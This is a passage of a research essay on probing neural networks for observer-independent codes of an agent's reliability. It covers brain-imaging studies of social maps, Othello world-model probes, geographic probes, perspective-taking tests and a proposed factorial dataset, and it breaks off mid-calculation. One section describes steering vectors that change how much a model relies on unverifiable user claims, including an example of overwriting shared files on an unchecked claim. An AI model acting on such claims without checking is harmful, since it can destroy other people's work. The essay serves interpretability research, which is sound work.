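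The evidence has limits. The researchers encouraged participants to treat the ranks as equally spaced. They also scanned only those who scored above 95% in training, which may have excluded people with a differently shaped map. A stronger grid-like signal was not associated with faster or more accurate choices. *Distance and grid-like codes support the navigation of abstract social space*, which had participants mentally cross a map of social values, reported only "some evidence" of grid-like activity in the prefrontal and entorhinal cortex. Its distance signals were in the precuneus and two visual regions.

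More importantly for agent-neutrality, the participants in Park and colleagues' experiments all learned the same competence ranks and treated them as fact, so the observer never varied. Neither dimension concerned goodwill, which is the part of trustworthiness most likely to depend on the observer.

### Experiments that compare the two frames

Chavez, Guthrie and Kapustka (2025), in *Person Knowledge Is Independently Encoded by Allocentric and Egocentric Reference Frames*, tested both frames in the same people. They studied 108 adults from 20 groups whose members knew one another, such as student clubs and work teams. Dolan (2025), in *Neuroscientists uncover a fascinating fact about social thinking in the brain*, describes the procedure. Participants first rated themselves and everyone else in their group for warmth and competence. Then, in the scanner, they saw a name with a word such as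 "happy" or "clumsy" and judged whether the word fitted the person.

The ratings give two kinds of similarity. If Bob rates Alice's warmth at 8, Carol's at 7 and his own at 3, then Alice differs from Carol by 1, which is an allocentric comparison, and from Bob by 5, which is an egocentric one. Chavez and colleagues checked whether each kind of similarity predicted which people would produce similar brain patterns.

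Allocentric and egocentric similarity both predicted brain patterns, but in regions that did not overlap. Allocentric similarity predicted patterns in the lower part of the medial prefrontal cortex, the posterior cingulate cortex and the outer part of the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes. Egocentric similarity was related to patterns in the upper part of the medial prefrontal cortex and in the anterior cingulate cortex, where the more a participant thought someone resembled them, the less similar the patterns for the two of them were. Robert Chavez, a co-author, relates this to theories that people need to keep themselves and others separate in their minds.

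The researchers also replaced each participant's ratings with the group's average, but according to Dolan, the participant's own ratings fitted the brain data better throughout. If Bob thinks Alice and Carol are alike but everyone else finds them very different, the patterns in Bob's brain would tend to match his own view. An allocentric code can therefore be a personal opinion. It compares Alice with Carol rather than with Bob, but another observer might compare them differently.

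The code may still contain information on which observers agree. Bob's ratings include both what he shares with the rest of the group and what is particular to him, so their better fit shows only that the personal part matters. To find out how much of the code is due to the target, one would have to apply something like Kenny's social relations model to the brain patterns.

Rodríguez Aramendía, Esposito and Kaplan (2025), in *Social knowledge about others is anchored to self-knowledge in the hippocampal formation*, tested whether people can leave themselves out when thinking about others if the task gives them no reason to think about themselves. Participants first rated how likely they were to do everyday things such as eating spicy food. They also rated two invented people and two social groups, city dwellers and villagers, on the same things. In the scanner, they learned that a stranger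 did something more or less than one of the invented people. "More" meant halfway from that person's rating to the top of a ten-point scale. They then decided whether the stranger was closer to one of the groups or to a "normal" group with a rating of 5.

Suppose the invented person's rating for spicy food is 4 and the stranger eats it more. The stranger's rating is then 4 + (10 − 4)/2 = 7. If the participant gave city dwellers an 8, the stranger is closer to them than to the normal group. The calculation does not use the participant's own taste for spicy food.

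Even so, patterns in the left hippocampus and entorhinal cortex reflected the gap between the participant's own rating and the group's. The evidence is fairly weak, because the analysis included 20 people and the effect in the hippocampus only just reached significance (p = 0.046 after correction within that region). The effect appeared for the groups but not for the invented individuals, though the difference between the two results was not significant. Rodríguez Aramendía and colleagues also point out that no study has shown that the hippocampus's role in social knowledge is specific to maps.

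If the effect is real, a code that looks allocentric may still contain traces of the observer. Rodríguez Aramendía and colleagues measured the size of the gap between observer and target but ignored its direction. If a code for honesty worked this way, it would put people with scores of 9 and 3 at the same point for an observer with a score of 6, since both gaps are 3. For an observer with a score of 3, the gaps would be 6 and 0. A probe trained with one observer would then put the targets in the wrong order for another. The order would stay the same if the observer's influence only shifted every estimate by the same amount, as a generous rater does.

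### Other people's choices, skills and friends

Brain regions can also switch whose values they encode. In Nicolle, Klein-Flügge and colleagues' *An Agent Independent Axis for Executed and Modeled Choice* (2012), participants chose between smaller sums of money soon and larger sums later, either for themselves or for a partner whose preferences they had learned. When they chose for themselves, a lower region of the medial prefrontal cortex encoded how much they valued the options, and a region above it encoded how much the partner would value them. When they chose for the partner, the lower region encoded the partner's values and the upper region encoded the participant's.

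The lower region represents the preferences of whoever the current choice is being made for, and the upper region represents the other person's. This makes the representation role-relative, like the emotion directions that Sofroniew and colleagues found for whoever is speaking. "Agent independent" in the title therefore doesn't mean "agent-neutral". A probe trained to read the participant's preferences from the lower region would read the partner's once the participant started choosing for the partner. The probe would look agent-neutral in a test that changed only the people, but would fail if the test changed their roles.

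*The Behavioral and Neural Mechanisms Underlying the Tracking of Expertise* (Boorman, O'Doherty and colleagues, 2013) came closer to studying reliability itself. Participants watched people and computer algorithms make predictions, and used the results to estimate how good each one was. Several brain regions that help us think about other minds, including the medial prefrontal cortex and the precuneus, represented or updated these estimates for both people and algorithms. This suggests that tracking expertise does not require a separate system for each type of agent. If the same were true of networks, the search would be easier.

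However, the estimates depended on the observer. When a prediction matched what the participants would probably have predicted themselves, they gave people more credit for being right than they gave algorithms, and penalised people less for being wrong.

Such a bias could make two observers disagree about the same record. Suppose Alice makes eight predictions, four right and four wrong. Bob would have made all the same predictions, and Carol would have made none of them. Each observer counts a correct prediction as 1.5 if they agreed with it, a wrong one as 0.5 if they agreed with it, and every other prediction as 1. Bob then counts 6 points for right predictions and 2 for wrong ones, so he estimates that Alice is right 75% of the time. Carol counts 4 points for each and estimates 50%. The weights are invented, but the example shows that a stored value for "Alice's expertise" can depend on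 who observed her even if it doesn't mention the observer.

Knowledge about relationships between other people provides a different test. In *Medial temporal lobe encodes cognitive maps of real-world social networks*, published in PNAS, Teoh and colleagues tracked changing friendships in a network of 187 people. They asked students to judge which pairs were friends, including pairs the students had never dealt with. Engstrom reports in *How Does the Brain Create Social Network Maps?* that the students' judgements best fitted Katz communicability, a measure that adds up all the routes between two people and gives longer routes less weight.

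Suppose Alice isn't friends with Dan or Erin, but she shares two friends with Dan and one with Erin. The shortest route from Alice to either of them is two steps. If each step multiplies a route's strength by 0.3 and we ignore longer routes, Alice's connection to Dan is 2 × 0.3² = 0.18 and her connection to Erin is 0.3² = 0.09. News about Alice is more likely to reach Dan than Erin, which you couldn't predict from the shortest routes alone.

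During the scans, the students looked at photographs and only had to say whether each person belonged to their network. Patterns in the right entorhinal cortex still reflected these indirect connections. Students whose patterns reflected the connections more strongly were better at predicting how news would spread. The right anterior hippocampus may instead have encoded friendships that the students had observed directly.

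"Alice and Dan are connected" is an allocentric fact because it doesn't mention the student. The code can still be allocentric even though students were less accurate about people further from their own friends, just as a city map can have more detail around its owner's home and still show every street in its proper place. But the code is not agent-neutral, because it describes pairs of people, as "Alice is unreliable to Bob" does.

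### Hypotheses for a search in networks

The studies suggest several forms that a code for Alice's reliability might take. The forms differ in what should happen to the code when the observer changes from Bob to Carol but the facts about Alice stay the same.

| Possible code | Evidence from the brain | Effect of changing the observer |
|---|---|---|
| Map centred on the observer | Tavares and colleagues | Alice's position changes with her relationship to Carol |
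| Map of the targets alone | Park and colleagues | Alice stays in the same place relative to the other targets |
| Separate maps in parallel | Chavez and colleagues | The observer-centred map changes, while the map of the targets could stay the same |
| Map with traces of the observer | Rodríguez Aramendía and colleagues | Alice's position shifts with the difference between Bob and Carol |
| Code attached to a role | Nicolle and colleagues | Nothing changes unless Alice's role changes too |

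If observer-relative and agent-neutral codes can occupy separate maps, finding an observer-relative code in one layer of a network doesn't rule out an agent-neutral code in another layer or along another direction of the same layer. Park and colleagues' results also suggest looking for competence and other traits together, because a probe for one trait could miss how the network combines them.

We might also expect networks to differ from brains. A brain belongs to one person, who usually cares whether Alice is a danger to them. A language model learns from text by millions of people, and has to predict what both Bob and Carol will write about Alice. This training might encourage a single agent-neutral estimate of Alice that the model adjusts for each writer, but it could just as well encourage a separate estimate for each point of view. Brain studies can suggest which possibilities to test,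 but they can't settle which one occurs in a network.

Similar fMRI patterns in two frames don't establish that the brain uses the same code in both. A voxel 3 mm across contains hundreds of thousands of neurons or more, and the scanner measures roughly their combined demand for oxygen. If a voxel had only four neurons, two might fire when the participant thinks "Alice is unreliable to me" and the other two when the participant thinks "Alice is unreliable to Bob". The scanner would record about the same signal both times, although the two codes share no neurons. A decoder trained on the individual neurons in one frame would fail in the other.

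The same uncertainty applies to the overlap between people and algorithms in Boorman and colleagues' experiment, and to the grid-like signals. Park and colleagues leave open whether the six peaks they found outside the entorhinal cortex come from grid cells in those regions or from input from the entorhinal cortex.

fMRI also has the same limit as a probe, since a region's activity may follow Alice's competence without contributing to any decision about Alice. In an open-weight language model, researchers can check directly whether two observers' views of Alice share a direction, and can use steering or patching to test whether the model relies on it.

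## What world-model studies teach about choosing the frame

A researcher has to label data to train a probe, and the labels often assume a frame. The same story could be labelled "Alice is reliable" or "Alice is on the speaker's side", and a probe may fail on the first label but succeed on the second. Something similar happened in research on world models, which are a network's internal representations of what its training data describe, such as the state of a game. One team reported that a small network had no simple code for the colours of the pieces on a board. A year later, another team found a simple code in the same network by labelling the pieces from the point of view of the player about to move.

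### The Othello network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on a board of 64 squares. A player who traps a row of the opponent's discs between two of their own flips the trapped discs, so a disc can change colour many times. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer transformer to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, each written as a square such as "A4". The main version learned from 20 million games of random legal play. The researchers did not give it the rules, a picture of the board or the colour of any disc.

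After training, the network's top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% for an untrained network. It had not simply memorised games. When the researchers removed every game that began with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, a network trained on the rest still had an error rate of 0.02%.

Li and colleagues then trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes had an error rate of at least 20%, not much better than the 27% on an untrained network. Small two-layer nonlinear probes had an error rate of 1.7%, and the team concluded that the network represented the board nonlinearly. They also changed the activations until a probe classified one square as a different colour, and the predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. The predictions contained 0.12 errors per position on average, compared with 2.68 without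 the intervention, so the network was using its representation of the board to predict moves.

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) studied the same network but labelled the discs "mine" and "yours", where "mine" means belonging to the player about to move. Linear probes for these labels were up to 99.6% accurate, compared with about 75% for black and white. Adding one of the new probes' directions to the activations to change a disc's owner also steered the network, leaving 0.10 errors per position, about as few as the earlier, more complicated method.

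An accuracy of 75% is roughly what a probe would get without any information about colour. About 53% of squares in Li and colleagues' data were empty, so a probe that identified every empty square and guessed the colour of the rest at random would be right about 76% of the time.

*Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) describes this code as egocentric. "Role-relative" is more exact, because the network has no colour of its own. It alternates between playing white and playing black, depending on how many moves it has received, as *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) points out. This frame also suits the game, because a legal move has to trap the opponent's discs between the mover's own, whichever colour they are. A network that encodes "mine" and "yours" can therefore apply one rule on every turn.

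### Why a linear probe can miss a neutral label

Let r be +1 if a disc is mine and −1 if it is yours. Let t be +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. If black counts as +1 and white as −1, then:

colour = r × t

| About to move | Disc is | r | t | r × t | Colour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Mine | +1 | +1 | +1 | Black |
| Black | Yours | −1 | +1 | −1 | White |
| White | Mine | +1 | −1 | −1 | White |
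| White | Yours | −1 | −1 | +1 | Black |

Suppose the network stores r and t along two directions and nothing else about colour. A linear probe computes a score, ar + bt + c, and predicts black if the score is positive. Getting the two black rows right requires a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0, which add up to 2c > 0. Getting the two white rows right requires −a + b + c < 0 and a − b + c < 0, which add up to 2c < 0. Since c cannot be both positive and negative, no linear probe can get all four rows right. With equal numbers of each case, a standard logistic probe ends up with weights of zero and does no better than chance.

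A nonlinear probe has no such difficulty. The expression |r + t| − 1 equals +1 when r and t agree and −1 when they differ, and a two-layer network can easily compute an absolute value. The success of the nonlinear probes therefore doesn't show that the network had computed the colours, because the probe could have computed them from r and t.

The same thing could happen with trust. Suppose Alice works for one of two feuding firms, Bob's or Carol's, and is honest only with her own side. A network might store whether Alice is on the speaker's side (r = 1 if so, −1 if not) and whether the speaker belongs to Bob's firm (t = 1) or Carol's (t = −1). Whether Alice works for Bob's firm doesn't depend on who is speaking, and it equals r × t. A linear probe for that neutral label would fail, even though the network contained the information needed to compute it.

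The argument depends on the label reversing when the speaker changes. In Othello it always does, because each player's "mine" is the other's "yours". Competence usually doesn't reverse, since a good accountant is usually good for both firms. If changing the speaker only shifts the estimate, a linear probe can still recover the agent-neutral value. Suppose the network stores that Alice is 2 points above the speaker's usual rating, and separately that this speaker's usual rating is 5. Her rating is 2 + 5 = 7, and a sum is a linear function. Intent is therefore more likely than ability to be hidden from a linear probe in a product of features, because goodwill towards one side of a conflict often means ill will towards the other.

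A network could also store the product itself along a third direction. *Compressed Computation* (2025) cites an observation by Marks that such directions are common in trained models. If a probe is trained only on cases where Bob's firm is speaking, it could learn either r or r × t, because the two are identical in those cases. They give opposite answers when Carol's firm speaks. In the toy network of *Compressed Computation*, reading the product took larger weights than reading the simple feature, so a probe with the usual penalty on large weights would tend to learn the simple one. In this example, the simple feature is the role-relative label "on the speaker's side".

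### Coordinates that do not depend on the viewer

Networks don't always use a relative frame. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) gave Llama-2 models the names of 39,585 places around the world and trained linear probes to predict each place's latitude and longitude from the residual stream at the last token of its name. They also trained probes to predict the coordinates of places in the United States and New York City, and the dates of historical figures, works of entertainment and news headlines.

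For the largest model, linear probes explained 91% of the variation in the locations of world places (R² = 0.91) and 84% of the variation in historical figures' years of death. Unlike in the original Othello study, nonlinear probes did hardly any better, so there was no sign of a hidden product. A place's latitude doesn't depend on where the reader is, and this is the best-known example of a language model encoding something in viewer-independent terms.

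However, the experiment never varied the viewer, for example by comparing passages written from Paris with passages written from Tokyo. The researchers presented most names alone or after a short prompt, and asking for the location in the prompt made little difference. They showed that a linear probe can read a viewer-independent property, but not that the model's encoding of that property stays the same when the viewpoint changes.

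Gurnee and Tegmark also raised the objection that a model might store only which country a place is in. A probe could then learn to output 46 degrees north for anything in France and 36 for anything in Japan, so the map would be in the probe rather than the model. To test this, they trained probes with one whole country left out and then tested them on that country. On an error measure where random guessing scores 0.5, the largest model's error rose from 0.07 to 0.16. The probes tended to place the missing countries in the right direction relative to the others, but not in the right position. The researchers considered this weak evidence that the model had learned a map of its own.

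Reliability probes have the same problem. If a network stores only that Alice is a nurse and Dan is a con artist, a probe can learn how reliable people in each occupation tend to be and appear to have found a representation of reliability. Leaving whole occupations out of the probe's training data would help expose this.

### Do decodable coordinates make a world model?

The strongest recent challenge concerns how much of the geographic information is already in the words themselves. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, repeated the analysis with static word embeddings, which give each word one fixed vector based on the words it tends to occur with. Averaging the vectors of the words in a name involves no reasoning about what it names, but the averages predicted coordinates with an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 and years of death with an R² of 0.42 to 0.57.

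Language models did considerably better than this, but much of their advantage came from putting places in the right country and people in the right century. Within those groups, every method ordered the items poorly. Fixed vectors for whole Wikipedia entries closed most of the gap and matched Llama-2-7B on years of death. *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (2026) offers a mathematical explanation for such results. It derives from patterns of word co-occurrence that coordinates in space and time should be easy to read linearly. In Wikipedia data, the months except May, which the analysis left out, formed a circle in the right order even after the researchers deleted the counts of how often months occur together.

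Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, used a simpler baseline, the spelling of the name. The idea is to measure what a probe adds beyond this floor, as a share of what it could add:

share recovered = (probe score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For world places, spelling alone gives an R² of 0.61, and the largest Llama-2 model reaches 0.91. The model therefore accounts for (0.91 − 0.61)/(1 − 0.61), or 77%, of the variance that spelling leaves unexplained.

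| Llama-2-70B probe for | Floor from spelling | Probe's R² | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.61 | 0.91 | 77% |
| US places | 0.46 | 0.86 | 75% |
| New York City places | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4% |
| Historical figures | 0.60 | 0.83 | 58% |

The New York result gives almost no reason to think that the model has a map of the city. Spelling alone doesn't explain the world result, but this doesn't contradict Barenholtz, because the model could have learned which words go with a place without arranging places on a map.

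A linear probe can succeed even on an untrained network. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) simulated inputs that depended on two hidden numbers. About 100 outputs from a random network were enough for a linear probe to recover both numbers almost perfectly. The researchers therefore suggest also predicting the activations from the hidden numbers. At a width of 1,024, the two numbers explained about 20% of the variation in the random network's activations, but 99% in a network trained with a penalty on large weights to report them.

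That test would be too strict for reliability. A language model's activations also encode grammar, topic and much else, so a real code for Alice's honesty might explain very little of the variation. Another of their proposed tests, training a probe under one condition and trying it under another, fits the question better and is much the same as cross-frame transfer.

The evidence for a world model is stronger for Othello than for geography. A city's latitude is the same in every text, so a model can learn to associate it with the city's name. An Othello board changes with every move, so the network has to work out the state of the board in each game. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) treats Othello as a compelling case of an internal model for this reason. The interventions also showed that the network's predictions depend on its information about the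 board. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) extended the work to seven kinds of language model and reported up to 99% accuracy in matching their internal representations to positions on the board, without labelled examples.

Garg found that the strength of the Othello evidence depends on the frame. A baseline that uses who placed each disc but ignores flips got 80% of squares right. The linear probe for black and white got 74%, so it provides no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear probe for "mine" and "theirs" got 99%, which closed 92% of the gap between its own baseline and perfect accuracy.

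An invented character's reliability is more like the state of an Othello board than like a city's latitude, because a network has to get it from the context. It can't tell from the name "Alice" whether this Alice repays her debts, so it has to use the story. It might still rely only on word associations, since stories about liars share vocabulary just as texts about France do. But even a crude association of this kind would be agent-neutral if it stayed the same for every observer.

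### Can AI models change their point of view?

Other researchers test whether models can use a frame other than their own. *4MT-VLM* (Frey, 2026) adapts a clinical test on which people with hippocampal damage do badly. The model sees a picture of a landscape with four peaks, then has to pick the same landscape from four new pictures. Colours and textures change every time, and in most trials the camera has also moved. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

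GPT-5.6 Luna, one of the sixteen vision-language models in the study, recognised every landscape from the original direction but only 31% after the camera moved. Gemini 3.8 Flash got 65% and 39%, and a human got 100% and 82%. Larger models did not cope better with the change of view. From the smallest to the largest version of Qwen2.5-VL, accuracy rose from 30% to 75% when the camera stayed still but fell from 29% to 20% when it moved.

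When Frey increased the typical difference in layout between the wrong answers and the right one from 7 to 31 metres, Gemini's accuracy on the moved views rose to 85% and GPT-5.6 Luna's to 55%. Frey concludes that these models have a map but it is too coarse. The open models did not improve significantly. When the camera had moved by 135 degrees, the sixteen models together were right only 15% of the time. This is below chance, which suggests that they were using a misleading shortcut, such as looking for a mirror image.

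Scores can also depend on how the input presents a layout. Li, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Build Spatial World Models?*, gave language models the same mazes as lists of connected cells and as grids of characters. With step-by-step reasoning, Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 80% to 86% of the smaller mazes from lists but only 16% to 34% from grids. A model that used a single internal map for both formats should show a smaller gap, unless it has trouble reading the grid.

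Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Space*, let models explore simulated rooms and asked them to write down a map as they went. The researchers then moved some objects. Models that received images often kept the old positions on their maps even after observing the new ones. Similarly, a model's representation of Alice's reliability might not depend on the observer but still be out of date because she has since started to lie.

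A model that fails to answer from another viewpoint may still have the information it needs. Leonard and Murray (2026), in *Cognitively-Inspired Tokens Overcome Egocentric Bias in Multimodal Models*, asked LLaVA-1.5-13B, a small open model, where objects were from the point of view of a figure in the picture. The model was always right when the figure faced the same way as the viewer and always wrong when the figure faced the opposite way.

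This has the same product structure as the Othello case. Let p be +1 if the object is on the right of the picture and −1 if it is on the left. Let a be +1 if the figure faces the same way as the viewer and −1 if it faces the other way. The object's side from the figure's point of view is p × a. A model that always answers p is always right when a is +1 and always wrong when a is −1.

The researchers then trained the model with extra tokens that encoded the figure's posture and orientation, which raised its score on the opposed views from 0% to as much as 100%. Training with the same information in ordinary words raised it to 85%. They also found units in the original model whose activity varied smoothly with the figure's orientation. Training increased the number of such units. The original model therefore seems to have had some of the information it needed without using it to change frames,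 although counting units cannot show how the model uses them.

Training data may be part of the cause. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Allocentric Perceiver* that a caption such as "the bag is to the left of the man" can mean the man's left or the camera's, and that captions rarely specify which. When they withheld the pictures from Qwen2.5-VL-7B, its accuracy fell by 14.8 points on questions from the camera's viewpoint but rose by 1.1 points on questions from other viewpoints. Converting the scene into the right frame first improved accuracy on questions from other viewpoints by about 10%. Writing about people is often ambiguous in the same way, since "Alice can't be trusted" usually leaves out who can't trust her.

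In several of these tests, "allocentric" means from another particular viewpoint, as in "on the man's left". This is more like "Alice is unreliable to Bob" than "Alice is unreliable". Frey's test comes closer to agent-neutrality because it requires recognising a layout from any direction, but a high score would show only agent-neutral behaviour, not an agent-neutral representation.

### Label the data in several frames

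Nanda and colleagues warn against "projecting our preconceptions" onto a network, because black and white seemed the natural labels to people. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models (2026)* reports a similar change of frame for a number puzzle on a nine-by-nine grid. Linear probes for the digit in each cell beat chance but were never perfect, so the researchers probed instead for which digits could still go there.

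For reliability, a researcher could label every passage in several ways: whether Alice is reliable in general, whether she is reliable to the speaker, whether she is on the speaker's side, and whether the person currently being described is reliable. The labels should also record who is speaking and who is affected. The researcher would then train a linear and a nonlinear probe for each label, using passages from all the frames, and separately test whether probes transfer from one frame to another.

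| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| A linear probe for the neutral label transfers to every frame | The frames share a direction |
| The neutral label fails but a speaker-relative label works | The code is role-relative |
| A probe trained in one frame is nearly always wrong in another | The label reverses with the frame |
| Only a nonlinear probe works | The label may be a product of simpler features |
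| Every probe fails | The information is absent, or nobody has tried the right label |

The second result would show that the network has the information, but not that it has an agent-neutral representation. Othello-GPT contains enough information to work out every disc's colour, yet its direction for "mine" picks out black discs on one turn and white discs on the next. A developer using such a direction to monitor Alice would have to know who was speaking and reverse the reading accordingly.

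Small networks whose input frame the researcher controls would be a good place to practise probing. Labash, Aru and colleagues (2020), in *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, trained simulated monkeys to take food only when a dominant rival could not see it. Some received the positions of the food and the rival on a fixed map, and others received them relative to themselves. Probing networks like these with labels in several frames would show whether the method can detect a known difference in the input's frame, and whether the network keeps that frame or converts it to another.

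Trying many labels also makes it more likely that one will pass by chance. If twenty useless labels each have an independent 5% chance of passing a test, the chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. The researcher should therefore choose the label on one set of stories and confirm it on another.

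## Building texts that separate the trait from the viewpoint

A probe can learn to distinguish an agent's reliability from the viewpoint only if the two vary independently in its training texts. If the victim narrates every story about an unreliable agent, for example, the probe might learn to detect complaints. Researchers can prevent this with a factorial design. They keep the agent's actions the same while varying the narrator, the person affected, the agent's role and the reader's stake, and write a text for every combination.

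### A small set of sentences

Suppose Alice, a manager, tells Bob whether she will raise his pay, and later she either raises it or doesn't. She keeps her word if she does what she said. The narrator can be Bob or Carol, a colleague with nothing at stake.

| Alice's word | Outcome for Bob | Bob narrates | Carol narrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kept | Good | Alice told me she would raise my pay, and she did. | Alice told Bob she would raise his pay, and she did. |
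| Broken | Bad | Alice told me she would raise my pay, and she didn't. | Alice told Bob she would raise his pay, and she didn't. |
| Kept | Bad | Alice told me she wouldn't raise my pay, and she didn't. | Alice told Bob she wouldn't raise his pay, and she didn't. |
| Broken | Good | Alice told me she wouldn't raise my pay, and she did. | Alice told Bob she wouldn't raise his pay, and she did. |

Alice keeps her word once when the outcome is good for Bob and once when it is bad, so a probe can't succeed by detecting good news. It can't rely on any single word either, because for each narrator, "would", "wouldn't", "did" and "didn't" each appear once when Alice keeps her word and once when she breaks it. A probe that only adds up a score for each word therefore can't get all four rows right, just as a linear probe can't work out an Othello disc's colour from whose turn it is and whether the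 disc belongs to that player. If a linear probe on a model's activations gets all four right and still works on new events, the model has probably compared what Alice said with what she did.

Many people wouldn't call Alice unreliable for giving Bob an unexpected raise. This makes the last row useful, because it separates keeping one's word from being good to people. A researcher studying goodwill could use the same sentences, with the outcome for Bob as a rough label.

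In these eight sentences, Bob is always the person affected. If a probe failed to transfer from the sentences Bob narrates to the ones Carol narrates, the cause might be the change of narrator or the change from "my pay" to "his pay". Adding eight sentences about Carol's pay, four narrated by each of them, would separate these two causes.

The narrator also affects how much a reader should believe. Alice's statement "I told Bob I would raise his pay, and I did" is weaker evidence than the same account from another narrator, since a manager who breaks her word might say the same. Each text could include the same payroll record so that the facts don't depend on anyone's testimony. A note at the start could identify Alice as the user, the assistant or someone outside the conversation, which changes her role without changing the rest of the text.

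Another line in the prompt could set the model's stake. A raise for Bob is bad for the model if his pay comes out of its budget, and good for the model if it earns a commission on his pay. A code for "Alice is a risk to me" should change with this line, while a code for "Alice is unreliable" should not.

A single event has 4 × 2 × 2 × 3 × 2 = 96 versions, given four combinations of word and deed, two narrators, two people affected, three roles for Alice and two stakes. Fifty events would give 4,800 texts. The other events should involve different activities, such as deliveries, repairs and loans, and each should have several paraphrases. Because names carry associations, the characters given each name should keep and break their word equally often.

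All versions of an event should go into the same set, either training or test. If the probe trains on Bob's account of the pay rise and is tested on Carol's, it could succeed by recognising the event, because the two sentences are so alike. For a fair test of transfer, the probe would train on Bob's accounts of forty events and be tested on Carol's accounts of the other ten.

### Matching everything except trust

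Lasnier, Froger and colleagues (2026) produced the most carefully matched texts about trust so far, in *TrustMI*. They used Claude Opus 5 to write 2,000 conversations in which a user makes a claim that an AI assistant can't check. Each conversation has two possible final replies. Both help with the request, but only one relies on the claim. In one example, a user claims to have told the other volunteers on a project to delete their copies of its files, and asks for the command to overwrite the shared version. The trusting reply gives a command that overwrites it unconditionally, and the distrustful reply gives one that works only if nobody has added anything new.

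This keeps distrust separate from refusal, since a model may well encode the two differently. The replies are also similar in length, averaging 165 words for the trusting ones and 174 for the others. The researchers checked 60 pairs by hand and agreed with 88% of the labels for which reply was trusting.

Lasnier and colleagues used the pairs to learn steering vectors that make a model rely more or less on what it reads. They learned one set to add to the user's words and another to add to the assistant's. Both sets came from the same conversations and both worked, yet they were nearly perpendicular. In six models, the cosine of the angle between them ranged from −0.06 to 0.17, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means the same direction. A model may therefore handle trust differently depending on whose turn it is. But vectors that point in different directions can have the same effect on behaviour,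 so low cosines don't prove that the underlying codes are different.

The vectors for the user's words did carry over to the outputs of an agent's tools, such as a list of bank transactions. When Lasnier and colleagues added the vectors to these outputs, the agent relied less on the outputs too. They also translated the conversations into Chinese, Spanish and French and learned new vectors for one model, Qwen3.5-9B. Vectors from different languages had cosine similarities of 0.56 to 0.64, so at least part of what they capture doesn't depend on English wording.

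However, the user's words are identical in both versions of a conversation, so the user is equally trustworthy in both. The versions differ only in how willing the assistant is to rely on the user. In terms of Kenny's social relations model, the vectors might change the observer effect, a general tendency to trust, without changing the assistant's estimate of the target. The vectors' effect on tool outputs fits this explanation well.

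The observer is also the assistant in every conversation. Some conversations put a third person at risk and others put the user at risk, but the events they describe also differ in many other ways, so comparing them wouldn't show whether a model's trust depends on who might get hurt.

### Choosing the labels

A researcher also has to decide what counts as the right answer for each text. There are four main sources of labels.

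| Source | Example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated trait | "Alice is reliable" | The probe may detect the adjective |
| Record of behaviour | Alice repaid nine loans out of ten | The probe may detect words such as "repaid" |
| Human rating | Readers give Alice 4 out of 5 | The label includes the readers' biases |
| Known outcome | Alice later repaid this loan | The text may not contain enough evidence to predict it |

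Sentences that state a trait directly are easy to write and unambiguous, and Bogdan and Lindsey used them for their lists of characters. But "Alice is reliable" mentions no observer, so the model doesn't have to separate the trait from anyone's viewpoint. A probe trained on such sentences can't show whether a model would form the same estimate from reading about Alice's dealings with Bob.

A record of behaviour requires the model to draw its own conclusion about the trait. In an invented story, the label is correct by construction, and the researcher can vary it by degrees by changing how many loans Alice repays. Human ratings are more useful for studying reputation, but averaging them hides how much the readers disagreed. Known outcomes allow a check against reality, as long as the text stops before the outcome. Even a perfect reader would predict some outcomes wrongly, since honest people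 sometimes can't repay.

Because these sources have different weaknesses, researchers could combine them. If a probe trained on records also works on stated traits and predicts outcomes, it is unlikely to depend on the word "repaid".

### Trustworthy reviews and the best of a thousand probes

Yeo and colleagues used human ratings of texts from *The PEACE-Reviews dataset* (Yeo and Jaidka, 2023), for which 700 people each described one good and one bad experience with an expensive product or service. Readers rated, on a five-point scale, how trustworthy each of the 1,400 accounts seemed. Yeo and colleagues counted ratings of 3 or more as high and the rest as low, so an account rated in the middle of the scale counts as trustworthy.

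They then gave each account to three language models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and asked whether its trustworthiness was "high" or "low". Before a model answered, they recorded the last-token output of every attention head, one of the parallel units in a layer that move information between tokens. They trained a separate linear probe on each head's output using 80% of the accounts and tested it on the other 20%. The best probes reached 66.5% accuracy in Llama 3.1 8B, 61.8% in Qwen 2.5 7B and 66.9% in Mistral 7B.

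Llama and Mistral each have 32 layers of 32 heads, or 1,024 heads in total, and some of them will do well by luck. The test set contains about 280 accounts. If a probe guesses at random and is right half the time, the standard error of its accuracy is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 280) ≈ 0.03

A single guessing probe will therefore usually score between 44% and 56%. But the best of 1,024 independent guessing probes will score about 3.25 standard errors above the average, or roughly 60% (50 + 3.25 × 3). The relevant baseline for 66.5% is therefore 60%, not 50%.

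This calculation assumes that the probes make independent errors and that the two classes are equally common. Heads in the same model share a lot of information, so their errors are correlated and the best guessing probe would probably score less than 60%. For example, if 1,024 heads behaved like 100 independent ones, the best guessing probe would average about 57.5%.

The classes, on the other hand, are not quite equal. Yeo and colleagues don't give the split, but one can work it out from their other results. They report F1 scores, which combine how many of the accounts a classifier labels "high" are really high with how many of the high ones it finds. For the original version of Qwen, the F1 score is 0.630 for low accounts and 0.460 for high ones, and the average weighted by class size is 0.536. If w is the share of low accounts:

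0.630w + 0.460(1 − w) = 0.536

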